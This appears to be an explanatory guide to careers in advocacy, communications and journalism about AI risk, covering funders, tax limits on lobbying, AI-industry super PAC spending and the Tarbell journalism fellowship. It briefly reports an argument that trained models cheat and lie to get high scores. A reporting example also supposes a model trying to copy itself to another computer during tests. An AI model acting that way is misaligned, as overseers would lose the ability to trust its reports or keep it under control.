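# Careers in advocacy, communications and journalism about AI risk

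## What these jobs are and whom they try to reach

People who work in advocacy, communications and journalism about AI risk are paid to tell the public, or the people who run governments and companies, what could go wrong with advanced AI. Some report for newspapers. Others campaign for laws, make videos and podcasts, or write for the institutes and companies that do the research. The job market is small, and philanthropy pays for much of it.

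AI risk means the possibility of severe harm from advanced AI, from deliberate misuse to loss of human control and extinction. Misuse is the more familiar worry. National security professionals, among them former under secretaries and retired flag officers, ranked it the most important threat to US national security in the survey behind the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. The think tank discloses in *AI and the Future of National Security* that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. Loss of control takes longer to explain. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard way of training chatbots on human ratings, made the case for worrying about it in the lectures presented in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He expects AI to speed up AI research sharply in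 2027 and 2028. He thinks that not long afterwards, billions of AI agents could outdo even top human experts in nearly every kind of work. He also argues that current training already produces models that cheat and lie to get high scores.

Experts disagree about how seriously to take AI risk. Field (2025) observes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that leading AI companies and scientists have compared the danger to nuclear war, while other experts doubt the whole line of research. This disagreement shapes the jobs, because reporters have to cover it and campaigners have already taken a side in it.

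### Four kinds of work

These jobs differ in their audience, which may be officials, company staff, the general public, or people who might join the field. They also differ in whether the person doing the work wants to bring about a particular decision or to help readers understand the issue better.

Reporters write for the general public and aim to inform. According to *Journalism*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, much of the job is choosing a story and an angle. The same facts about a new delivery app can become a piece about clever engineering or about downtown traffic. The readership is often smaller than outsiders imagine. Kelsey Piper, then at Vox, told 80,000 Hours in 2019 that her median story drew 15,000 to 20,000 readers and that some drew 2,000, which could still be worthwhile if the right person was among them. That person may well be an official. *The case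 for journalism on AI* gives scrutiny of proposed regulations and safety standards as one of the main uses of such reporting, and the people drafting the rules are an obvious audience for it. Reporters can therefore have the same audience as lobbyists, but their aims differ.

From here on, advocacy means paid work to get particular people to take a particular decision, through persuasion, coalitions or public pressure. One expert quoted in 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* wants advocates "laser focused on what specific action they want specific people to take". For example, when OpenAI tried to turn itself from a nonprofit into a for-profit company, campaigners sought to influence the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were both investigating the plan. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a litigation nonprofit, helped organise a coalition letter about the safeguards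 that would be lost. Encode AI, a youth-led campaigning group, filed an amicus brief, which is a submission to a court by someone who is not a party to the case. The attorneys general eventually imposed several controls, though it is hard to say how much of that was due to the campaigners.

Company staff can be the audience too. The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index that scores the behaviour of the companies developing the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Campaigners also sometimes address one group through another. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy advocacy nonprofit, published a poll of voters on AI and national security along with a call for Congress to act.

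Independent explainers are writers, podcasters and video makers who choose their own subjects. Most want their audience to understand more, and some also want recruits. In its review of fieldbuilding, which means finding and training people for AI safety work, 80,000 Hours includes its own podcast, its video channel AI in Context, and AI 2027, a written scenario of very fast AI progress, because projects like these are often a newcomer's first contact with the subject. To reach strangers, 80,000 Hours chose a story over a general argument for the channel's opening video, reasoning that people who don't yet trust the speaker will still sit through a story. One reader objected that a set of specific predictions needs more trust than an abstract argument does. Newsletters draw a narrower audience, but 80,000 Hours says legislative staff and AI company employees spend a lot of time on Twitter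 and Substack, so a blogger may reach the same people a lobbyist is trying to meet.

Communications staff inside an organisation speak for their employer, who decides what their job is and whom they try to reach. At a campaigning group, they turn policy positions into messages that journalists, lawmakers and voters will take in, and a good message helps win the policy decision. At a research institute, the same person might spend a month making one paper understandable. At a frontier AI company, they also look after the company's reputation.

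People often fall on both sides of these lines. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, writes the newsletter *Import AI*, which reads as independent explanation, though he has a very large stake in the subject. The organisation behind AI in Context has views about what its viewers should do with their careers. The two questions are still worth asking of any job advert, since the job title often won't answer them.

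### Why a journalist is not an advocate

The same donor can fund both campaigners and reporters. The Future of Life Institute campaigns and part-funds the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which trains reporters and pays their salaries during newsroom placements. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, whose headline is clearly critical, reports that NBC disclosed the connection when it published a Tarbell fellow's work.

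Journalists and campaigners differ in whom they answer to and what counts as doing the job well. The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) in the United States puts serving the public first in its code of ethics. It asks journalists to avoid political activities that may compromise their impartiality, and to deny donors favoured treatment. If a reporter finds that an AI safety bill would do nothing about the danger it is supposed to address, that is a good story and the reporter should publish it. A campaigner for the bill who finds the same flaw will probably raise it privately with the bill's sponsor, which is acceptable because campaigners don't have the reporter's duty to inform the public.

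Barbara Allen of the Poynter Institute, which trains journalists, says in a passage in the textbook chapter *Codes of Ethics*, "Protester or journalist. Pick one." In her view, a reporter at a demonstration may not even join in the chanting.

Newsrooms that take donations rely on an editorial firewall, a rule that funders have no say in what reporters cover, who covers it or how. AJI, the institute behind the news site NOTUS, follows the standard of the Institute for Nonprofit News, which lets donors support coverage of a topic but gives them no right to review the content. These arrangements are also common outside AI coverage. The Institute for Nonprofit News now has 450 members, and foundations have given nonprofit journalism organisations eleven billion dollars worldwide since 2009, according to figures in CJR, the *Columbia Journalism Review*. Still, choosing which topic to fund gives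 a donor some influence over coverage. Critics of the Tarbell fellowship raise this concern, and the Tarbell Center responds in Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that it keeps "a strict firewall" between its funding and what its fellows write.

*Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, written by an employee, gives two reasons for that policy. First, the staff are probably wrong about some things and would never find out if they supported only people who agreed with them. Second, placing like-minded reporters at every outlet would make people suspicious and lead them to accuse Tarbell of manipulating the press. Someone who privately wanted advocacy could still accept the second reason. The first is harder to fake, because it commits Tarbell to paying for reporting its own staff dislike, which the employee says it often does.

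A journalist can hold views without being an advocate. Tarbell runs *Transformer*, a publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* sets out the editors' core views, invites disagreement on other questions, and says that funders take no part in selecting stories. Readers can allow for these views because they are stated openly. 80,000 Hours lists the two occupations separately on its website, with advocacy among the AI-focused careers and journalism under "other top paths".

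### Insider and outsider advocacy

Insider advocates seek influence through direct, mostly private relationships with officials or company staff. On a good day, they might spend an hour with a congressional aide discussing the wording of one clause.

Outsider advocates seek influence by changing what the public, the press and voters say and demand. They organise protests, boycotts and call-in campaigns, and try to get on the news.

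Many organisations do some of each, and people in the field disagree about which works better. For most of its short history, though, the AI safety field had hardly any outsiders.

### From private research to public campaigns

In 2017 only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI, by 80,000 Hours' count; by 2025 there were more than a thousand. Most were researchers. Those who wanted to influence decisions tended to work at a frontier AI company, a government office or a think tank, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the "inside game". This approach got results. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included transparency requirements for AI, Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 included testing and transparency rules that safety advocates had pushed for. The Trump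 administration later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to soften and delay its act.

In the open letters of 2023, AI companies and scientists asked the world to treat AI safety as a global priority, as Field describes. Outsider campaigns could then cite the companies' own words.

Campaigning groups followed. PauseAI and Stop AI held street protests, and in 2025 a few activists in the Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. Michael Trazzi spent a week without food outside Google DeepMind's London office, having concluded after a small one-day protest that companies do not respond to protests that short. Turnout stayed low. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, attributed this to temperament, saying that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". On the other side, Leading the Future, a network of political funds with backers from the AI industry,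 launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour a pro-AI agenda.

Public statements have continued. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute released a poll of 1,004 likely US voters to accompany a "Pro-Human AI Declaration", and reported that more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI systems. A campaigner's poll deserves the same caution as a company's, particularly when respondents choose between pairs of opposing statements that the campaigner supplied. Donor-funded reporting grew over the same years, including work by Tarbell's fellows in established newsrooms and by the specialist outlet *Transformer*.

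### Why 80,000 Hours now lists advocacy as a career

80,000 Hours' career review bases part of its case on a survey of AI safety leaders, who it says identified advocacy as the most under-resourced subfield relative to its importance. This is almost certainly the February 2026 survey that preceded that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the field. One question asked respondents to choose up to three of 14 subfields as "most important to direct significantly more resources to". Of the 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers, 58 answered this question. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and China–US relations. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 percent.

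"Under-resourced relative to its importance" is a fair paraphrase of that question, but the respondents were voting on where extra money and people should go, and nobody asked them how well advocacy works. The 59 respondents were also an unusual group. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and anyone who believes that has good reason to want stronger warnings.

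Other assessments reach similar conclusions, though they come from much the same circle of people. In a review commissioned by the research group Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens looked at 77 organisations and found policy advocacy and communication neglected. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, which also relies on the summit survey, estimates that US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Its author runs a think tank that does this kind of work and tells readers to discount the essay's claims accordingly. The essay's firmest figure comes from outside the field, from the watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. These figures do not show that more campaigners would have changed the outcome.

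80,000 Hours does the kind of public work on AI risk that it recommends to others. In 2025 it narrowed its whole strategy to helping the arrival of human-level AI go well, and made communicating how people can reduce the risks one of its priorities. In September 2026 it published an article on how AI cyberattacks could lead to human extinction. Despite its own involvement, it rates this work only as "sometimes recommended", depending on personal fit.

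Training figures give some support to the claim that this work is neglected. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train people for AI safety, estimate that AI safety programmes will take about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and roughly 300 fellows in everything else. But neglected work may still offer few vacancies. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts around 500 people in non-technical AI safety organisations worldwide and estimates that about a fifth of them do advocacy, which makes roughly a hundred jobs, though the number may have grown since the count.

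## How money reaches the jobs

A donor's money can pass through more than one organization before it pays someone's salary. One example is a young reporter who covers AI at NBC News on a Tarbell fellowship. Much of Tarbell's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give through Coefficient Giving, a foundation that was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, according to Semafor. The foundation makes a grant to Tarbell, which pays the reporter, and NBC provides the desk, the editor and the assignments.

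Tarbell is an intermediary, an organisation that passes donors' money on as fellowships, grants or salaries. Choosing individual people is slow, and a foundation may not know the trade well enough to do it. Policy work has intermediaries too. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy also funded, places fellows in think tanks and government offices, according to the Washington Examiner.

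Advocacy groups have told 80,000 Hours that they sometimes struggle to find good candidates, partly because advocacy has no established fellowship like those that bring people into research. Instead, a foundation or a rich individual usually gives money directly to a campaigning group, which hires somebody for a year or two.

### Who gives, and how much

Coefficient Giving provides money in many of these chains. It is Tarbell's largest donor. In June 2025, still under its old name, it gave $1 million to The Argument, a centre-left magazine. It has also funded Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that uses cartoons to explain AI risk and related ideas. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch found $2.785 million in grants from Coefficient Giving to the channel. He added the other grants he knew of and an allowance for those he didn't, and estimated the total at about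 $3.5 million. Rational Animations then told him that the real total was $4,395,132. Other totals compiled from public grant lists are likely to miss some money too.

Tarbell reports that the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have each given it between $100,000 and $1 million. Much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Tarbell has also received support from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pools donations to build up effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. A sister fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, gave about $300,000 over three years to Robert Miles, whom most people named first when Abramovitch asked them about AI safety YouTubers.

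Manifund often works with much smaller sums. It runs a website where donors can fund individual projects, and it gives budgets to "regrantors", such as Abramovitch, to distribute as they see fit. One maker of short videos received a Manifund grant of $2,000 a week. Abramovitch's spreadsheet listed the total as $24,000, but the video maker wrote in to say that the grant had run for four weeks so far, which comes to $8,000.

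These donors are less independent of one another than they appear. The Washington Examiner reports that Open Philanthropy has funded the Future of Life Institute, so a group's grants from both may come from the same fortune.

### Money from readers, sponsors and companies

Some people who do this work never need a grant. Subscriptions and advertising pay for staff reporters at national newspapers, who cover AI because readers want to know about it. Many media companies now also take a cut when readers buy products they recommend, as Semafor's media editor, Max Tani, points out. But newsroom budgets are under strain. NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after it took on a Tarbell fellow whose salary came from outside NBC.

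Podcasters and video makers can sell sponsorship. Advertisers pay more when the host reads the advert aloud, because listeners trust the host. *The Cognitive Revolution*, an interview podcast about AI, earned about $500,000 over two years by Abramovitch's rough count, against costs of $750,000, including the value of the host's time.

Frontier AI companies pay their communicators out of revenue and investors' money. OpenAI has hired senior Democrats to lobby in California and Republicans to deal with the federal government, according to Semafor. Foundations also employ communicators directly. Coefficient Giving added political communications staff in 2025 after a series of critical stories in Politico, and its director of communications is a former executive editor of *Time*. These jobs don't end when a grant runs out, though a company can still cut them.

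### What a grant does to the job

An employer that knows its income for only the next eighteen months can't honestly promise a three-year contract. Campaigns often last longer than eighteen months. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced his first AI safety bill in California in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it seven months later. His second, SB-53, became law in September 2025. A campaigner who signed a one-year contract when the first bill was introduced would have needed a renewal about seven months before SB-53 became law.

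Many grants come with a stated purpose. If a foundation pays a group to make a video series, the group can't use the money to hire a press officer, even if it badly needs one. General support, which the group can spend as it likes, is worth more to it than the same sum with conditions.

Conditions on a grant don't always limit its effect. The $1 million grant to The Argument was "to support journalism on policies related to abundance, progress, and economic growth". The Washington Examiner lists several pieces critical of AI companies that The Argument has published since, and implies that the grant had something to do with them. The grant's stated purpose gives little support to that reading. But a grant that covers one part of a magazine's costs leaves it more to spend on everything else, and an outsider can't easily tell which articles the grant helped fund.

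Dependence on a few donors is the largest risk for people in these jobs. Suppose a group of ten people gets 70 percent of its income from one foundation. If the foundation changes its priorities, the group will lose the money for seven of its ten salaries when the current grant ends, unless the director finds more before then. Funding has also disappeared suddenly, as when the FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022 after the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Rational Animations had $400,000 from the fund, but it had a larger backer in Open Philanthropy. A group funded only by the Future Fund would have been in serious trouble.

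### How tax status limits the work

Two kinds of US nonprofit, both named after sections of the tax code, do most of this work. A 501(c)(3) is an ordinary charity. Donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, which can save a rich American about a third of the gift. In return, the charity must stay out of election campaigns entirely (Joint Committee on Taxation, *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment*, 2022). It may lobby only within limits.

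Lobbying here means only attempts to influence specific legislation, either directly or by urging the public to contact legislators. A video that asks viewers to call their senator about a named bill is lobbying, and the charity has to count its cost as such. A documentary about how AI could go wrong isn't lobbying. Briefing an attorney general about OpenAI's restructuring isn't either, because no legislature votes on the restructuring.

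By default, lobbying cannot be a "substantial part" of what a charity does, but the law gives no figure. Most charities can choose a numerical limit instead by making the 501(h) election, which they can do at any time by filing a one-page form with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. Churches and private foundations can't use this option, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*.

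Under the election, the limit depends on how much the charity spends on its mission in a year. The Code of Federal Regulations divides that spending into slices and allows a smaller percentage of each successive slice. A legal white paper from Political Law Briefing (2026) gives the same percentages. The limit for a charity that spends $2 million is calculated as follows.

| Yearly spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Charity spending $2 million |
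|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Anything above $1.5 million | 5%, until the total reaches $1 million | $25,000 |
| Total | | $250,000 |

The charity can spend the whole $250,000 on direct lobbying, but no more than a quarter of the total, $62,500, on "grass-roots" lobbying, which means appeals to the public to contact legislators.

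Small charities may spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying than large ones. The charity in the table may spend 12.5 percent. A charity that spends $17 million reaches the $1 million cap, which is less than 6 percent of its spending. The cap stays the same for larger charities.

If a charity goes over the limit, it pays a 25 percent tax on the excess. The charity in the table would owe $12,500 if it spent $300,000 on lobbying. A charity that regularly goes over the limit can lose its tax exemption.

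Salaries count towards the limit, so staff who spend part of their time lobbying have to record their hours. The $62,500 for public appeals covers about one modest salary, with nothing left for adverts or software. Unpaid volunteers use up none of the allowance because they cost the charity nothing, which helps groups that can recruit them.

A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby for its cause without limit. It may also support candidates, as long as this isn't its primary activity. People usually take that to mean less than half of its spending, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains. Its donors get no charitable deduction, and it doesn't have to name them publicly. Some campaigns run a charity and a 501(c)(4) side by side, with staff who divide their hours between the two.

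In England and Wales, a charity may campaign for a change in the law if that serves its charitable purpose, and the law sets no numerical limit on such campaigning. A charity can't have a political purpose or back a party or candidate.

### What the AI industry and its allies spend

American donors can also fund election spending through a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. Super PACs have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The largest AI-focused super PAC is Leading the Future, which wants a single federal framework to override stricter state laws.

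Three households had supplied $75 million of its $75.54 million by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, had given $12.5 million each.

Leading the Future announced far more money than it reported in its filings. It said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS, but its own FEC report for 2025 lists receipts of $50.3 million. By April 2026 it claimed more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated 501(c)(4) that doesn't disclose its donors, and some may never have arrived. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs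 out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give another $25 million.

The table below covers only the lead committee. The June balance comes from Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and the October figures come from Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*, which uses FEC data.

| Up to | Received | Paid out | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
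| 31 December 2025 | $50.3 million | $11.0 million | $39.3 million |
| 31 March 2026 | $75.5 million | $24.4 million | $51.1 million |
| 30 June 2026 | not given | not given | $31.5 million |
| 14 October 2026 | $76.0 million | $52.2 million | $23.8 million |

Leading the Future received very little money after March, less than half a million dollars in six and a half months. It could afford this because it had saved so much, but a campaigning group with a year's money in the bank could not.

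Of the $52.2 million paid out, $47 million went to other committees, so adding the committees' totals together counts that money twice. A better measure is independent expenditure, money spent on communications for or against a candidate without the candidate's involvement. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* reports $37.3 million of it across 50 races, in a count from late November 2026. Half supported Republicans and 28 percent supported Democrats. The remaining 22 percent, $8.2 million, paid for attacks on one Democrat, Alex Bores.

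Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. Using FEC records, Sledge (2026) found in The Intercept's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Leading the Future and its rival, the pro-regulation Public First network, together spent $21.3 million opposing or supporting him. If the two counts are compatible, Public First's side spent about $13 million supporting him, more than his opponents spent against him. He still lost the primary in June. He later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's findings.

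After the primaries, the industry's side grew cautious. Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October. Together, the AI super PACs put 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

AI super PACs lost their largest general election bet when Darline Graham, a Republican, lost the Senate race in South Carolina. Leading the Future's network had spent $5.2 million to support Graham. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed also lost. They may have lost for reasons that had little to do with AI.

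The filings are incomplete. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog says breaks the disclosure rules. Other companies spend separately. The anonymous tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) attributes $1.9 million of spending up to 22 June to Meta.

### Anthropic's money and the Public First network

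Industry money also funds advocacy for regulation. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) with three linked super PACs, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, founded it. At the end of June 2026, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Like Leading the Future's $140 million, the total is self-reported, and it can't be checked against a donor list because a 501(c)(4) doesn't publish one.

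The largest known donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The company has a stake in how governments regulate it. Anthropic (2026) says that both gifts are for public education and policy work and can't be used to influence the election of any candidate.

Few outsiders knew about that restriction at first. After the February gift, several newspapers and *Transformer* assumed that the money would pay for election adverts. Anthropic disclosed the condition only after *Transformer* asked. As *Transformer* points out, the misunderstanding probably helped Public First, because politicians who favoured safeguards could believe that a rich ally would defend them, and other donors could see Public First as a group worth joining.

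The restriction may limit Public First Action's election spending less than it appears to. If Anthropic's $40 million covers policy staff and public education, the group can save other donors' money for elections. Politics also can't be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity, so each dollar the group spends on education leaves room for almost another dollar on politics before politics becomes half of the total. This doesn't show that Anthropic intended either effect.

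People at Anthropic also make election donations in their own names. Axios reported that the bipartisan Public First super PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million to a pro-regulation super PAC (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

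The published figures don't support the claim in Citation Needed's *Networks* that Anthropic is the chief funder of the whole network. The company's $40 million is at most about two fifths of what Public First Action says it has raised, once the July gift is added to the June total, and none of it may go to elections. Still, the source of much of the election money was unclear that summer. In July the three super PACs had reported $9.2 million in receipts and $20.8 million in spending. Super PACs must report large advert purchases within a day or two, but they don't have to name their donors until the next periodic report.

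Election spending on either side creates few lasting jobs, because it goes to advertising and consultants, and most of that work stops when the election ends. Anthropic's restricted gifts can't buy election adverts, but they can pay the salaries of people who write, brief and campaign in years without an election.

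## Reporting jobs and funded fellowships

Journalism about AI has an established fellowship for newcomers, which advocacy groups lack. The Tarbell Fellowship gives people a summer of training and then nine months as a reporter in a newsroom. Fellows then compete for jobs on the AI beat, meaning jobs in which they cover AI continuously. People cover the beat as staff reporters, as freelancers or in their own newsletters.

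### The AI beat

A staff reporter has a salary, an editor and usually a lawyer who reads risky stories before publication, but has to cover whatever the outlet needs. On the AI beat that includes product launches, lawsuits, company finances and data centres, so someone who took the job to write about loss of control may spend most weeks on other topics. That work is still useful, because a reporter who has followed a company's finances for a year knows whom to call when one of its safety researchers resigns.

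Freelancers can stay with a single subject for as long as editors will buy stories about it, but they have to pitch each story and aren't paid for the weeks they spend on one that falls through. Many first learn the trade on staff. Varsha Bansal, who investigates AI companies from Los Angeles, worked for two Indian business dailies before she went freelance, and now writes for *WIRED*, *The Guardian* and *TIME* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *Tech Policy Press Announces 2026 Fellows*). Lam Le, a freelancer in Hanoi who covers technology and labour, used to be a staff reporter at the technology magazine *Rest of World*.

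A specialist newsletter depends on its subscribers, and its owner runs a small business as well as writing. Casey Newton already had a successful newsletter at The Verge, a technology site, when he left to found Platformer. Interviewing him in The Verge's *Platformer's Casey Newton on leaving Substack* (2024), his former colleague Nilay Patel called small newsletters a bright spot in an industry with huge layoffs almost every week. Newton had just made a kind of decision that staff reporters never have to make. He had moved Platformer off its host, Substack, because Substack let Nazi publications earn money there. The new host turned out to be much cheaper.

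Other reporters read the specialist newsletters too. In November 2026, voters in several parts of the United States approved bans or restrictions on data centres, and the technology journalist Kevin Roose wanted to know how this would affect the frontier AI companies. He drew on SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about chips, in a segment broadcast that week by the American public radio network NPR (2026). SemiAnalysis had found little danger to the computing capacity due in 2027, because much of it was already built. The votes could affect the capacity planned for 2028, most of which had not reached the construction stage. A reporter without that source might have written that the votes would slow AI down immediately.

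### A model release, a leak and a safety report

When a frontier AI company releases a model, it usually publishes test scores and a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the company's own safety tests. It may also brief some reporters beforehand under an embargo, an agreement not to publish until a set time. A reporter with a few hours to work through the material needs to find out who ran each test and whether the rival models in the comparison were tested under the same conditions. It also helps to call researchers outside the company, who can explain whether a higher score makes any difference to the public. The story that runs that day may be short, and a better one often comes a week or two later, after outsiders have tried the model.

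A leaked document takes longer to report because the reporter has to confirm that it is genuine, perhaps by finding a second person who has seen it, and that it is a final version rather than a rejected draft. The reporter also has to protect the source. A file can contain hidden information about who opened or printed it, and a story can identify someone by including a detail that only three people knew. Under the Society of Professional Journalists' code, reporters should consider a source's motives before promising anonymity. Motives on this beat can be mixed. For example, a former employee may be frightened by what the company is building and also own shares in a competitor. Before publication, the reporter gives the company a chance to respond, and it may offer a correction or send a letter from its lawyers.

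AI companies' safety reports are public, but they can run to hundreds of pages, and the news may be in a single table. Comparing a report with the previous edition is a good way to find it, because a company that has dropped a test or weakened a promise has little reason to point out the change.

The reporter then has to word the story carefully. If testers report that a model tried to copy itself to another computer in 3 percent of runs, the reporter has to find out whether this happened in a simulation, what instructions the testers gave the model, and whether they had switched off the safeguards that customers get. Depending on the answers, "AI tries to escape" could be a fair headline or a badly misleading one.

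### What editors hire for

Liza Lin, a technology reporter who covers China, told Knight Science Journalism, a fellowship programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that breaking stories comes from "sticking to a beat for a long time", building expertise and earning people's trust. Newcomers can't have done that yet, so employers have to look for signs that they will.

The 2026 advert for the Tarbell Fellowship, Journo Resources' *Tarbell AI Journalism Fellowship, Tarbell Center*, has the fullest list of those signs. It lists a deep interest in AI and its effects on society, the ability to grasp the core of a new topic quickly and write about it on a tight deadline, and persistence, since reporters email strangers all day and most decline. Newsroom experience is "desirable but not necessary", and work on a student newspaper counts. Common backgrounds among fellows include technology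 journalism, machine learning research and AI governance.

The last quality on the list is open-mindedness, which means wanting the truth about a story even when it conflicts with what the reporter believed. This is probably the hardest for people who come to journalism because they worry about AI risk, since they will eventually have to report that an alarming result doesn't hold up.

Tarbell has changed how it describes the applicants it wants. The announcement for the 2025 Tarbell Fellowship said that ideal applicants "are concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". A year later, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, 2025) called for people "thinking deeply about the implications" of the technology, which could include sceptics. The Washington Examiner reports that the centre's website says it judges applicants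 on journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideology. The older wording might well have discouraged sceptics from applying, though it doesn't prove that Tarbell ever turned down a good one.

### The Tarbell Fellowship, step by step

Applications for the Tarbell Center's 2027–28 fellowship opened on 28 September 2026 and close on 22 November. According to the center's *Fellowship* page, applicants who pass the first stage do a work test in December or January. Tarbell then interviews candidates in January and February, and newsrooms interview them in February and March. Fellows find out in late March that they have a place.

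Newsrooms interview candidates before Tarbell announces its choices, so a candidate presumably has to convince an editor as well as Tarbell. This makes the fellowship more like an ordinary job than a scholarship, and it gives the host newsroom some control over who joins its staff even though somebody else pays.

The nine-week training begins on 7 June 2027. It is remote and full time, with guest lectures and graded assignments on both AI and journalism. In mid-August, fellows meet for a week of workshops and talks, with travel and accommodation covered. In 2026, senior fellows also had to spend about five extra hours a week during the training helping to mentor other fellows and run workshops.

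The placement runs from September 2027 to May 2028. Fellows work as reporters inside the newsroom and may be able to stay for an additional year. Past hosts include CBS News, *TIME*, *MIT Technology Review* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom. The 2025 hosts also included much smaller publications, such as Platformer and ChinaTalk. Fellows at a small newsletter will probably get more of the editor's time than those at a national broadcaster, but they will have a less well-known name on their CV.

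The fellowship is mainly for people who already have the right to work in one of the places where partner newsrooms are based: Hong Kong, London, Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco, Seattle and Washington. The Tarbell Center warns that it rarely sponsors visas and needs the newsroom's agreement to do so. The 2026 advert had been more encouraging, inviting talent "from around the globe" and offering help with visas in some cases.

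### What fellows earn

Advertised pay has risen with each cohort, and the definition of a senior fellow has changed.

| Cohort | Fellows | Senior fellows | Experience required of seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | up to $50,000 | not listed | not listed |
| 2026 | $60,000–80,000 | $90,000–110,000 | five years |
| 2027–28 | $75,000–120,000 | $115,000–135,000 | seven years |

In 2026, a reporter with six years' experience could apply to be a senior fellow and earn at least $90,000. In the 2027–28 round, the same reporter would be an ordinary fellow, earning between $75,000 and $120,000. Ordinary fellows' pay now depends on experience as well as the cost of living, so six years' experience should raise the reporter's pay within that range, but the guaranteed minimum is $15,000 lower than before.

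The figures may not all cover the same number of months. The 2025 stipend was for the nine-month placement, so $50,000 equalled about $67,000 a year. Journo Resources listed the 2026 pay as an annual salary at the top of its advert and as a stipend for the placement further down. If the latest figures are annual, pay has risen less steeply than the table suggests. Applicants should ask which period the money covers and whether it includes the summer training, because they can't hold another job during those weeks.

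Tarbell pays a larger share of a reporter's salary than some comparable programmes do. Report for America (2026), which places reporters in local American newsrooms, covers half of a reporter's salary in the first year, up to $27,500, and a third in the second. The newsroom has to pay the rest from the start. That makes it harder for a poor newsroom to take part, but a newsroom that does take part already has some of the salary in its budget. A Tarbell host that has paid nothing towards the salary has to start paying all of it when the fellowship ends if it wants to keep the fellow.

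### Grants for single stories

Tarbell also gives grants of $1,000 to $20,000 to working journalists. Both freelancers and staff reporters can apply from anywhere in the world. The money can cover any reporting cost, including the journalist's own time, as Roush (2026) notes in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*. Pay for their time is especially important to freelancers, because an outlet's fee for an investigation may not come close to covering the months it took.

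The Tarbell Center offered grants of up to $15,000 for AI reporting in the summer of 2025, according to *Tarbell Center opens grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2025). In its June 2026 round, the center asked for stories about frontier AI companies, AI policy, military and government use, jobs, and China, and for explanatory pieces. A reporter who wants to try the beat without leaving a current job could start by applying for one of these grants. They would have to compete with experienced journalists, though, and a grant of this size won't support anyone for long.

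### Ten million dollars for newsrooms

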